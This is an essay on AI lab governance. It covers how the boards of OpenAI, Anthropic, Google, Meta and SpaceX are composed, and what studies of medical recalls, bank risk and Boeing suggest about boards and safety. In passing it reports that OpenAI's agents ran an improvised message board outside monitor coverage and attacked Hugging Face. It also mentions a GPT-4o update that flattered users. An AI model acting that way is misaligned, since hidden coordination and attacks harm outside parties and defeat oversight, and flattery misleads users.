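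Google DeepMind has two internal councils that could be involved in decisions to delay or withhold a model. *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King, that reviews projects and advises teams. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks and recommends safety measures. Legg has worried about these risks for longer than almost anyone in the industry, so his council is probably better informed than any committee of Alphabet's directors. But its members work for Google, and nothing in these descriptions gives either council a veto.

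The framework also lets Google count its own release as adding less risk if another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar clauses in their policies. The three labs have very different boards, which suggests that competition influenced these clauses more than the directors did.

### Thirteen days with Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would roll out soon. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google first gave access to vetted security specialists through its Fairwind Program. In early tests, Argon had found a critical flaw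 that earlier models had missed in software used by hospitals around the world. The same skill would help an attacker. Google planned to use the testers' feedback to strengthen its safeguards, and gave no date for a wider release.

That release came on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Only paying subscribers got the model in the Gemini app, as dpa-AFX's *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026) reported. A version with looser limits on cybersecurity work remains available only through Fairwind, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*.

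The longer-lasting restriction matters more, because Google gives up sales for as long as it keeps the version with the fewest limits from most customers. It lost little over the thirteen days and had a product to advertise throughout. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has sections on independent external testing and on loss of control, so Google published far more about Argon than it had when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

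A staged launch can be a way to get a model to some customers sooner, rather than a sign of extra caution. Under the framework, Google may skip the full assessment of dangerous abilities for a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers if the same unnamed governance function accepts the risk.

Google's executives announced both stages, and none of these accounts mentions Alphabet's directors. The Risk and Compliance Committee may have seen the test results first, but if so, it was reviewing a plan that managers had already made cautious. They had clear reasons for caution that week. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra two days before Google's announcement, and Google had signed the White House accord one day before it. Google was also taking part in a voluntary government scheme for pre-release access to models.

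### Restraint that depends on one person

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all delayed or limited a product on safety grounds, although their directors get their seats in very different ways. Meta and Google did so without strong boards, which suggests that restraint does not require one. So when OpenAI holds back a model, the decision alone is weak evidence that its safety committee changed the outcome, because managers at a company without such a committee did something similar in the same season.

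This does not show that boards are useless, because the delays differed in length and cost, and four companies are too few to separate the effect of a board from that of the model, the competition or the person in charge. Useful evidence would come from cases where managers wanted to launch and directors objected. Zico Kolter's testimony about two requested delays at OpenAI comes closest, and there is no comparable testimony from Meta, SpaceX or Alphabet.

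The main argument against relying on founders is that their restraint lasts only as long as they want it to. Muse is a good example, if the three anonymous people are right. The safety concerns remained in August, but Zuckerberg's view of the competition had changed, and nobody at Meta had the power to hold him to the earlier decision. Google also reversed itself in February 2025, when it removed the commitment ruling out weapons from its 2018 AI principles.

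More independent boards have also let promises lapse, as Anthropic's did with the commitment to pause. But someone had to persuade those directors, whereas Zuckerberg could decide on his own and could just as easily have released Muse in April.

A founder's voting control can also lengthen a delay. Investors could not have removed Zuckerberg for keeping Muse off the market while smaller companies released agents, and they cannot remove Musk if he decides to hold back Grok. Founder control makes a lab's conduct depend on one person's judgment, so it doesn't reliably lead to speed or caution. This is why Meta and xAI could behave so differently with such similar voting structures. Outsiders have little warning if that person's judgment changes or the shares pass to someone else.

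Directors who cannot outvote a founder can still exert some influence by insisting on recording an objection, or by resigning and explaining why. At Meta, a Delaware company, they also have a personal reason to do so, because shareholders can sue them. In July 2025, on the second day of trial, Zuckerberg and several current and former directors settled a suit in which shareholders accused them of failing to oversee the company's compliance with an earlier privacy agreement. Zuckerberg could not use his votes to end the case. SpaceX's directors have less reason to fear such suits. The company reincorporated in Texas in 2024, and a law passed there the next year lets a listed company bar suits of this kind by shareholders who own less than 3% of its stock.

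## Gender, expertise and business ties on today's boards

To object to a launch, a director has to notice that something is wrong and then say so to colleagues who would rather go ahead. People who want more diverse boards at AI labs usually hope that diversity will make one or both of these more likely. They use "diverse" in three senses. Demographic diversity is about who the directors are, for example how many are women. Professional diversity is about what they know, such as AI safety, security, law, medicine or finance. Diversity of interest is about their ties, for example whether they work for the chief executive, run a company that buys the lab's models or belong to a firm that owns shares in the lab.

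A board can do well on gender balance and badly on independence. Anthropic's six directors include two women, a larger share than on either of OpenAI's boards. One is Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister. The other is Yasmin Razavi. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic* (2026) lists her employer as Spark Capital, an investor in the company. Both may be excellent directors, but each has ties to the company's managers or investors.

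### Six boards in December 2026

The table counts voting directors, using the latest known membership at the start of December 2026. A safety researcher is someone who has done technical research on making AI systems safe. Running a safety team or sitting on a safety committee does not qualify. Employees are people who work for the lab or its parent company. The last column counts other directors whose firm buys from the company or owns its shares. Shares that directors own personally do not count. An empty cell means the count is unconfirmed.

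| Board | Directors | Women | AI safety researchers | Employees | Others with known customer or investor ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 | At least 4 |
| OpenAI Group | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 | At least 4 |
| Anthropic | 6 (1 seat vacant) | 2 | 1 | 2 | At least 1 |
| Alphabet | 10 | 2 | None known | At least 1 | |
| Meta | 12 | | None known | At least 1 | |
| SpaceX | 9 | | None known | At least 2 | At least 6 |

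The two safety researchers on OpenAI's boards, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, vote only on the Foundation's board. They attend board meetings of OpenAI Group, which builds the models, only as observers, so the Group's board has no voting member who has researched AI safety. The Foundation's safety committee can still block a release, so the lack of a voting safety researcher matters most for the Group's other decisions, such as budgets and executive pay, which affect how much safety work gets done.

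The only safety researcher on Anthropic's board is its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That probably makes him better able to judge a worrying test result than any chief executive of a large listed company, but the board is supposed to check his judgment. Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy at OpenAI, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*. She does not count under the table's rule because that was a management job, though it gave her more contact with the subject than most directors elsewhere have had.

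The other directors' expertise is mostly in running large organisations. Chris Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper before he worked in the White House, according to Anthropic (2026). Vas Narasimhan is a doctor who spent a year at the World Health Organization and later ran drug development at Novartis, the company he now leads. OpenAI's boards have a doctor, a lawyer and a retired general. Alphabet's two women are Frances Arnold, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, and Robin Washington, a former finance chief of the drug company Gilead. Their backgrounds are varied, and somebody who has supervised clinical trials or military networks knows a lot about how things go wrong, but that knowledge is less useful for noticing that a test of a model was too easy.

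Business ties are the hardest to count, because companies rarely publish their customer lists. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes every member of the Foundation's board in mid-2026 except Sam Altman as independent. They include the chair, Bret Taylor, whose start-up Sierra builds customer-service agents partly on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo, whose company Quora offers those models through its Poe app. Two bank chief executives who joined in July bring the number of directors with business ties to four. At SpaceX, five directors are investors, and a sixth is an executive of Google, which bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015.

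A tie can also develop after a director joins. Financial Express reports that Anthropic has launched a product called Claude Science, set up a molecular biology laboratory and, in April 2026, bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for $400 million in stock. Narasimhan became a director the same month. Novartis could become a customer, partner or competitor of this business. His knowledge of medicine is a good reason to want him on the board, but the job it comes from may one day give him a conflict of interest.

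### Three men in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, two of its six members were women, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Both left in the settlement that brought him back, which put Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo in charge of a nonprofit whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. *Non-profit motives*, a magazine article from that month, had called the previous directors "humanity's representatives". The three men on the new board had careers in American technology and government, and seemed unrepresentative of humanity as a whole.

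Critics also objected to Summers because in 2005, as president of Harvard, he had suggested that differences in innate ability might help explain why so few women reached the top of science and engineering. His defenders have said he was raising a hypothesis for discussion, but it was an awkward history for one of three people overseeing a technology with known problems of bias.

In December 2023 two Democratic members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, wrote to OpenAI urging it to diversify its board quickly. They connected the AI industry's lack of diversity with bias and discrimination in its products. This concern is separate from catastrophic risk, since a model that rates women's job applications lower does harm even if it could never help anyone build a weapon. People who have experienced discrimination may be quicker to ask whether anyone has tested for it. But directors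 don't see individual outputs, so the link between who sits on the board and how a model treats job applicants is indirect.

Other critics cared more about the new directors' loyalties. Gizmodo called them "big fans of Altman" with experience in politics and profit-seeking business. The same objection would have applied to three women who admired Altman.

These complaints were easy to conflate in 2023 because the settlement had reduced every kind of diversity at once. Toner and McCauley were the board's only women and two of its three outsiders, and Toner and Ilya Sutskever were its specialists in AI policy and safety. The next appointments made the complaints easier to tell apart. In March 2024 Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined and Altman returned, so three of the seven directors were women, a larger share than before the crisis. OpenAI said it chose the three women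 for their experience in leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation, and did not say whether the criticism had influenced its choice.

The board had no safety researcher until Kolter joined five months later, so by spring 2024 OpenAI had addressed the demographic complaint but not the one about expertise. The share of women has since fallen. Simo left to run a division of the company, and all six directors who have joined since March 2024 are men: Paul Nakasone, Kolter, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Christiano and two bank chiefs, David Vélez and Robin Vince. Women now hold two of the Foundation's eleven seats.

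### Two bank chiefs who are also customers

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that Vélez and Vince would join both its boards. It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the same day, probably by coincidence, since recruiting directors takes months. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, and Vince runs BNY, an American bank more than 240 years old. Vince was also to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to list its shares.

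Both banks use OpenAI's products, and OpenAI profiles them as customers on its website. Not For Private Gain warns that this may create conflicts of interest. Under the restructuring agreements, most of the Group's directors and all members of its audit, compensation and nominating committees must be independent. But the Group's board decides which outside relationships compromise independence.

A Nasdaq listing would add the exchange's limit on payments, but a bank is unlikely to spend as much as 5% of a frontier lab's revenue on the lab's models. The stricter rule for audit committees bars members from accepting consulting or advisory fees from the company. Under that rule, buying AI from OpenAI would not disqualify Vince, but selling it financial advice through his bank could.

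The tie could matter if the safety committee delayed a model that the banks were waiting for. The banks' chief executives would have a reason to want it sooner, and perhaps to stay on good terms with the OpenAI managers who set prices and choose early users. But a large bank can buy from another lab, and a few weeks' delay would hardly affect its profits. Banks are also frequent targets of fraud and hacking, so a dangerous model released too early could hurt them more than most customers. A customer therefore has a weaker reason for haste than an employee or investor with a stake in the lab.

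D'Angelo's record supports this. Quora was already offering OpenAI's models through Poe when he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, so the business tie didn't make him deferential. But Poe also competed with ChatGPT, and some observers suspected him of wanting to damage a competitor.

There is a good case for the two bankers. The OpenAI Foundation says they combine innovation with "disciplined governance", and Vince was chief risk officer and treasurer during his 26 years at Goldman Sachs. In 2011 American regulators told banks to have their financial models tested and challenged by people who had not built them and had no stake in their use. A director used to that practice might ask who checked OpenAI's safety tests and whether those people reported to the managers who wanted to launch the model. A company preparing to sell shares also needs someone who can question its accounts. NeoFeed reports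 that OpenAI wanted executives who had led large listed companies.

OpenAI could reduce the remaining doubts by publishing what the banks pay it and when the two men would recuse themselves. Its announcement of their appointment mentions no recusal arrangement. When Christiano joined, the OpenAI Foundation noted that in his government job he would recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal would be harder on the Group's board, because only five of its nine directors would remain if all four with known customer ties recused themselves. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their duties to each, but this does not remove any conflict of interest they may have.

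### What exchanges and governments require

American rules no longer push listed labs towards diverse boards. In 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a Nasdaq rule that required companies to publish figures on their directors' gender, race and sexual orientation. Most companies also had to have at least two diverse directors, one a woman and the other a member of a racial minority or LGBTQ+, or explain why they did not. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck the rule down by nine votes to eight, holding that the securities laws gave the commission no authority to approve it.

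California had gone further with a 2018 law that required listed companies based in the state to have at least one woman on the board by the end of 2019, and three on boards of six or more by the end of 2021. A Los Angeles judge ruled in May 2022 that the law violated the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and courts also rejected a companion law on directors from underrepresented groups. Anthropic and Alphabet, each with two women, would have been one short of the 2018 law's requirement.

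Hong Kong's stock exchange still requires boards to have at least one director of a different gender from the rest. The rule has applied to companies seeking to list since July 2022, and companies already listed had until the end of 2024 to comply. The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax listed there in January 2026, so both had to meet this requirement, which OpenAI's three-man board of 2023 would have failed.

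None of these rules requires directors to understand AI or to be independent of the chief executive. A lab in Hong Kong could comply by appointing one of its own executives. This makes the rules a poor tool for restraining model releases, though it isn't a flaw given that they were meant to open boardrooms to women.

### Whether dissent changes anything

When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it said that governance is stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Directors with similar careers tend to share assumptions, and those who owe their position to the chief executive have a reason to keep doubts to themselves. A director from another field may ask a question that the others think too obvious, which can make it easier for a colleague to admit the same doubt.

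Experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s support the last point. He asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one actor gave the right answer. A launch decision is harder because nobody can see the right answer, but the pressure to agree is likely to be similar.

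The argument that a board's makeup affects decisions to delay or withhold models is strongest for expertise and freedom from business ties. Being a woman does not make a director more likely to object to a particular test result. Looking for women to appoint may still help indirectly, if it leads a board to search beyond the chief executive's friends and former colleagues.

Critics of the argument reply that dissent is useless without information or power. OpenAI's agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May 2026, two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and the software that monitors models' written reasoning was not running on those tests. If nobody told the directors, even the most varied board could not have objected. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder could replace even informed directors who objected.

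The reply is mostly right, but directors can also ask for information rather than wait for it. In 2022 Toner asked for the paperwork behind three approvals that Altman had described, and found it for only one. A more trusting director might not have asked. A sceptical director can therefore uncover some problems herself, provided she knows that a decision is coming and managers have to answer her. She is much less likely to discover incidents that nobody has mentioned.

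Outsiders can see very little of this, because labs do not publish how directors vote on models. OpenAI has disclosed that its board unanimously approved the terms of the 2025 restructuring. The board also adopted the safety committee's powers by unanimous written consent in 2024, but Delaware law requires every director to agree when a board acts without a meeting, so that vote does not show how much they had argued. Any unanimous vote can follow serious disagreement, because directors often settle their differences beforehand.

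## What statistical studies find on board makeup and safety decisions

There are too few frontier AI labs to reveal statistical patterns, so researchers can look to other industries, where companies with many kinds of boards have made thousands of decisions about unsafe products. The most relevant study finds that medical companies recalled dangerous products faster when they had more women on their boards. Studies of how boards affect financial risk have produced conflicting results. In nearly all of this research, it is hard to tell whether directors changed a company's behavior or whether companies that already behaved that way tended to choose those directors.

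### Women directors and medical recalls

A product recall resembles a decision to hold back a model. In both cases, managers have evidence of a problem but may not know how bad it is. Acting costs money and embarrasses the company, but waiting may hurt people outside it. In April 2025, OpenAI in effect recalled an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

*The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls between 2002 and 2013 by 92 listed companies that make drugs, medical devices and similar products. The researchers counted recalls from records they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, and senior officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these companies, supplied the timing. They could then measure how many days a company took to start a recall after first learning of a defect, which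 outsiders normally can't see.

Women held 14% of board seats on average, ranging from none to 45% at individual companies, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, so a lasting difference between companies, such as a more careful culture, could not produce the result. They also adjusted for factors that change over time, including sales, number of products, past recalls and the share of independent directors.

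The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by severity, and the results differ between them.

| Class | Likely harm from the defect | Number of recalls with more women on the board | Time to recall with more women on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious injury or death | No reliable change | 16 days shorter |
| 2 | Temporary or reversible, or a remote chance of serious harm | No reliable change | No reliable change |
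| 3 | Unlikely to cause harm | 30% more | No reliable change |

These figures are for an increase of one standard deviation in the share of women, or roughly one more woman on a board of ten. The differences are larger between all-male boards and boards with at least one woman. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* reports that companies with a woman on the board started class 1 recalls 28 days sooner, a reduction of 35%, and made 120% more class 3 recalls, or 12 more per company. Both estimates for the most dangerous defects imply that a company typically took about 80 days to act, so 28 days is a substantial gain.

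The extra class 3 recalls may be the better evidence of a change in attitude. These recalls involve faults such as a misprinted label, which companies have a lot of freedom to ignore. Industry executives told the researchers that such defects are easy to hide from regulators, according to Down To Earth's *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*. A decline in product quality seems a less likely explanation for the rise, because the researchers adjusted for quality and worse products would probably have led to more of the serious recalls too.

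Compared with companies with all-male boards, the time to a severe (class 1) recall was about 23% shorter with one woman on the board, 45% shorter with two and 62% shorter with three or more. These estimates look more like a steady decline than the threshold that press coverage emphasized. Friedman, for example, writes in *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards* that a single woman made no difference to the speed of severe recalls and that boards needed at least two. The researchers did not count the 23% figure as an effect because it could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't show that one woman has no effect. All three estimates are imprecise, and more than half of the yearly observations dropped out of this part of the analysis because they came from companies with no class 1 recalls.

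Wowak and colleagues don't know why the pattern exists. They suggest that women directors follow rules more strictly and pay more attention to customers, but they did not observe any board meetings. "It would be very rare for a board of directors to order a recall," one of them, Dave Ketchen, told Citeline. Managers decide, and he thinks directors affect the decision by setting a tone.

In interviews, two managers described how this can work. At one company, a committee of managers had three days to prove that a recall was unnecessary. If it failed, the company recalled the product. At the other, the committee had unlimited time to prove that a recall was absolutely necessary. Both managers said their boards had set these expectations. At a third company, the board had approved a bonus of up to $30,000 for a manufacturing manager, about a quarter of his pay, if his products had no recalls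 that year.

An AI lab's board could set the same kind of default even if its directors couldn't interpret test results. When OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to their own tests in June 2026, they advised that there was no need to stop. Under the first company's rule, they would have had three days to show that continuing was safe. The rule seems a more useful lesson from the study than the number of women on the board, since directors of either sex can adopt it.

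The study bears less directly on launches. A recall starts from a known defect in a product already on sale, and the FDA has rules about what to do, whereas a lab deciding on a launch may have only an ambiguous test result and its own written policy. If women directors speed up recalls mainly by insisting on the rules, they would have fewer rules to insist on at a lab. OpenAI's two boards, Anthropic's board and Alphabet's board each have two women, so the finding gives little reason to expect those labs to behave differently from one another. Three of the study's researchers later called the share of women an imprecise measure of a board's diversity, according to Eggleston, in *Researchers Assess Pros and Cons of Mandating Female Board Representation*.

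### Whether women directors monitor more closely

Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Women in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Governance and Performance*, studied what directors do rather than products, using data on 1,939 large and medium-sized American companies from 1996 to 2003.

The researchers first looked at attendance, because directors get most of their information at meetings. American companies must name any director who misses more than a quarter of the meetings, and women were about 30% less likely than men to be named. Men also attended better when more of their colleagues were women, even after the researchers accounted for better attendance by new directors. Women were more likely than men to sit on the audit, nominating and governance committees, but less likely to sit on the committee that sets executives' pay.

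The researchers then tested how boards treated a chief executive after a bad year. At a company with no women directors, a large fall in the share price relative to the market raised the chance that the chief executive would leave by about 10 percentage points. For a board that was 40% women, their model predicts a rise of about 15 points, but this is a projection because women held only about 9% of seats in the data. The share of independent directors made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for women directors, much as in the study of co-opted boards.

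The OpenAI board of 2023 had this quality, and critics say its replacement lacks it. But closer monitoring did not make companies more profitable. In a simple comparison, companies with more women on the board were worth more relative to their assets. When Adams and Ferreira compared each company with itself over time, the relationship turned negative. They think some boards can monitor so much that managers stop confiding in them. But more women seemed to help at companies with strong takeover defences, although the statistical evidence for this is thin.

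If that exception is real, it is relevant to labs. Investors cannot easily take over Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, so directors are one of the few checks on those companies' managers. If managers and directors lost confidence in each other, a lab's board would also lose much of its information.

### Whether diverse boards take fewer risks

*Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker, 2018) found that large American companies with more diverse boards had steadier share prices, borrowed less and paid higher dividends. The study covered 1996 to 2014 and measured how much each company's directors differed in gender, age, ethnicity, college attended, financial expertise and experience on other boards. The results support the theory that directors with different views talk one another out of extreme decisions, rather than the opposing theory that they quarrel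 and produce erratic ones.

Firms with diverse boards did not avoid every kind of risk. They spent more on research and got more patents for each dollar. This counts against the idea that a diverse board would make a lab timid about research in general. It also means such a board might approve more ambitious projects, some of which could be dangerous.

The size of the effect is in doubt. In the working paper, which used 21,572 yearly observations, Bernile and colleagues first estimated that a one standard deviation increase in diversity was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in the annual volatility of a company's shares. But risky companies may choose their directors differently from safe ones, which would distort this estimate. To address this, the researchers used airline routes, which affect who joins a board but should have no other connection to risk.

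Directors prefer boards that they can reach on a nonstop flight, so a company tends to get a more diverse board if the directors who live a nonstop flight from its headquarters are a diverse group. Airlines don't choose routes based on the volatility of one company's shares, so the researchers could treat this part of a board's diversity as close to accidental. By this method, the same increase in diversity cut volatility by 24 percentage points, thirty times the first estimate.

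The size of this effect is hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. An effect this large would mean that a moderate change in who sits on the board could turn a company of average risk into one of the least risky in the sample. The researchers argue that the simple comparison understates the effect because risky companies deliberately choose diverse boards. But the airline method may be imprecise, since flight routes explain only a little of who joins a board, and such a weak link can greatly magnify small errors.

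Other researchers disagree even about whether diverse boards raise or lower risk. Bernile and colleagues cite one study that found more volatile results at companies with ethnically diverse boards, and another that found more risk-taking at banks with more women directors. *Women on board* (Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff, 2016) found that women directors had no effect on the riskiness of a company's shares. Riskier companies in its data did have fewer women directors, but the CFA Institute (2016), which certifies investment professionals, says this could be because risky companies appoint fewer women or because women prefer to join safer ones. The difference in risk disappeared once the researchers accounted for these choices.

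*Board gender diversity, firm risk, and the intermediate mechanisms* combines the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and concludes that women directors reduce the risk of large losses linked to poor disclosure, without making boards reluctant to invest in growth. Combining studies reduces the role of chance, but it cannot correct an error that most of them share. If many of the studies attributed low risk to women directors when safe companies were simply more likely to appoint them, the average will contain the same mistake.

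All these studies measure risk to shareholders. A lab's share price could stay stable while the lab released models that harmed people who own no shares. Bernile and colleagues found that diversity reduced risk less when more of the directors had joined after the chief executive. Most of OpenAI's directors did, so even a favourable reading of this research would imply only a modest effect at OpenAI.

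### Independent boards in the financial crisis

The 2007–2008 financial crisis provides evidence on whether independent directors protect a company when something goes badly wrong. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 large banks, insurers and brokerages in 30 countries. The firms' shares lost 29% on average between January 2007 and September 2008, and firms whose boards were more independent lost more.

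Erkens and colleagues checked the companies' earlier volatility and expected chance of default, and found no sign that independent directors had pushed managers to take bigger risks before the crisis. The difference in losses arose during the crisis, when companies with more independent boards raised more money by selling new shares. Selling shares at a very low price costs existing shareholders money, but it protects lenders by making bankruptcy less likely. When the researchers left out the companies that had raised capital this way, the link between board independence and losses was no longer statistically significant.

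A result that looks like a failure of independent boards may instead reflect their caution. Companies that raised more capital were less likely to disappear from the stock market during the crisis than similar companies that raised less. The trade-off is similar when a lab delays a model, because shareholders lose revenue while much of the benefit goes to other people. Judging labs' boards by share price could therefore make the directors who did the most for safety look the worst.

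In the study, independent directors seem to have acted once the danger was obvious, but their companies had entered the crisis with about as much risk as the others. Erkens and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion by the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach that a board's independence may matter only for rare decisions, especially in a crisis. If so, independent directors at a frontier lab would help after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face but do little to prevent one.

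Companies in which investment funds held more of the shares took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it. This fits the worry that investors push labs to move fast, but banks had a particular reason to take risks, since governments insured their deposits and might rescue them.

The study also counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent. Major customers and large investors would meet that definition, so the results provide little evidence about the stricter kinds of independence that people want for labs. The researchers say they did not try to estimate how much capital the companies should have raised.

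### Boeing before and after the crashes

Boeing is the best-known recent case of a board that paid too little attention to safety. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down.

Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the main claim to go ahead under the duty of oversight that the ice cream case had strengthened. The court had to assume at this stage the shareholders' factual claims were true, but many of them came from Boeing's own board papers. According to the judgment, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety before the crashes, and the directors had no regular time to discuss it. Managers chose when to tell the directors about safety. After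 the first crash, the directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe.

Some of Boeing's directors in 2018 knew the industry well, including a former airline chief executive and a former head of General Electric's aircraft engine business, so the common criticism that the board lacked the right expertise is only partly true. Almost all the directors were independent under the stock exchange's rules. Three were women, which met the recall study's threshold, yet Boeing's aircraft kept flying for more than four months between the crashes. The board most clearly lacked a group of directors responsible for asking about safety, and a reliable way for bad news to reach them.

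The directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns. It had already set up a board committee on aerospace safety in August 2019.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the bolts that held the panel in place. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the company for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. At the time of the accident, Boeing's board had had a safety committee for more than four years.

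Boeing might have had more accidents without the committee, and one company's history isn't enough to tell. But the accident, like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, began in routine work far below the board, where a safety committee's legal powers don't help much.

### Boards that change after trouble

Boeing also shows how a simple comparison could mislead. It had no safety committee before the crashes and created one because of them. A researcher comparing aircraft makers in 2020 would have found a safety committee at the company with the worst recent record, and might have concluded that such committees are useless or even harmful.

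The same thing happens with individual directors. Liu, Malik and Schoenfeld (2022), in *Falling through the Glass Ceiling*, studied who leaves American boards after a company has to correct its published accounts. Women are less likely than men to leave in an ordinary year, but after a correction they are significantly more likely to leave than the men on the same board, particularly when the chair is a man. Comparing boards after the corrections would therefore show fewer women at the companies with bad accounts, even if the women who left had done nothing to cause the problem and had perhaps tried to stop it.

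OpenAI's board also lost both of its women after the dispute of November 2023, so comparing the board of early 2024 with the company's conduct in 2023 would get the order of events backwards. The company later appointed Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano to its board while critics were attacking its safety record. If labs add safety researchers mostly when they are in trouble, the presence of those researchers on boards will correlate with trouble.

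Cautious companies may also choose cautious directors. A founder who worries about AI risk will tend both to set up an unusual board and to hold back a dangerous model. Unusual boards and withheld models would then be correlated even if boards had no effect on launches. Anthropic is the obvious example, because the same people designed its trust and restricted Mythos Preview.

With enough companies, researchers can reduce these problems by comparing each company with itself over time, as the recall study did, or by using chance differences in location, as Bernile and colleagues did. Neither method removes the problems entirely. A company that appoints its first woman director may hire a new head of quality in the same year, and a comparison over time will attribute the effects of both changes to the director. Wowak and colleagues ran several further checks, including a test of whether recalls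 affected later appointments, but they could not assign directors to companies at random.

A newer study with better data, *Board Gender Diversity and Workforce Composition, Compensation, and Retention* (Sandvik, 2025), uses confidential census records to follow American companies before and after they appoint their first woman director. Companies did this in different years, so those that had not yet done so serve as a comparison. After the appointment, women made up more of the workforce, mainly because more women in the better-paid half stayed. The study does not examine safety, but it suggests that one new director can affect what happens well below the board, which the recall study's conclusion depends on. However, a company that was already becoming friendlier to women might also have appointed a woman to its board, so this method does not fully rule out other causes either.

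### What governance grades measure

A study of labs would need a measure of how careful each one is. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, publishes one called the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades each company on subjects such as its risk assessment, its safety framework, the harm its current products do, and its plans for controlling much more capable systems. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI and Meta got lower grades.

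Comparing these grades with the labs' boards would not show that labs without a controlling founder are safer, because one of the graded subjects is governance and accountability, for which the index considers a company's legal structure. A lab with an unusual board can score better partly because it has one, whether or not the board makes the lab safer.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish and on their answers to a questionnaire. This is reasonable, since outsiders have little else to go on, but it rewards openness and good written policies more directly than restraint. A company that quietly delayed a model for two months would get no credit for it. Kolter's two formal requests for a delay became public only because he had to testify in court. The December 2025 edition also came out before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and before the accidents and pauses of 2026,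 so it does not cover how each lab behaved when caution required large sacrifices.

The index is more useful for showing which labs have made commitments that a director could later hold managers to. The grades don't cover whether any director does so.

### Six labs and twenty arrangements

There are too few frontier labs for statistics to settle whether boards matter, even with a perfect measure of restraint. Suppose a researcher compares six labs, three with strong boards and three with weak ones, by whatever definition she prefers. She finds that all three labs with strong boards held back a dangerous model and none of the others did.

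This looks convincing. To see how often it would happen by luck, assume that boards make no difference, so that any three of the six labs were equally likely to be the ones that held back. The number of ways to choose three labs from six is

(6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20.

Only one of the 20 possible groups of three labs is the group with strong boards, so a perfect match would happen by chance 5% of the time. Many fields treat 5% as the borderline for taking a result seriously, so the strongest pattern six labs could produce only just reaches it. If the researcher would also have reported the opposite pattern, in which all three labs with weak boards held back, the chance of finding one or the other doubles to 10%.

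Anything less than a perfect match is almost no evidence for the theory, though most people would see some support for it if two of the three labs that held back had strong boards. Nine of the 20 possible arrangements give that result and one gives a perfect match, so luck alone would produce a result at least this good half the time.

The researcher could also define a strong board in many ways, such as by counting independent directors, women, safety researchers, directors who joined before the chief executive, or committees with the power to delay. If these five traits were unrelated to one another and each divided the six labs three and three, the chance that at least one would match the labs' restraint perfectly by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. She could define restraint in several ways too, so she would probably find some match by luck.

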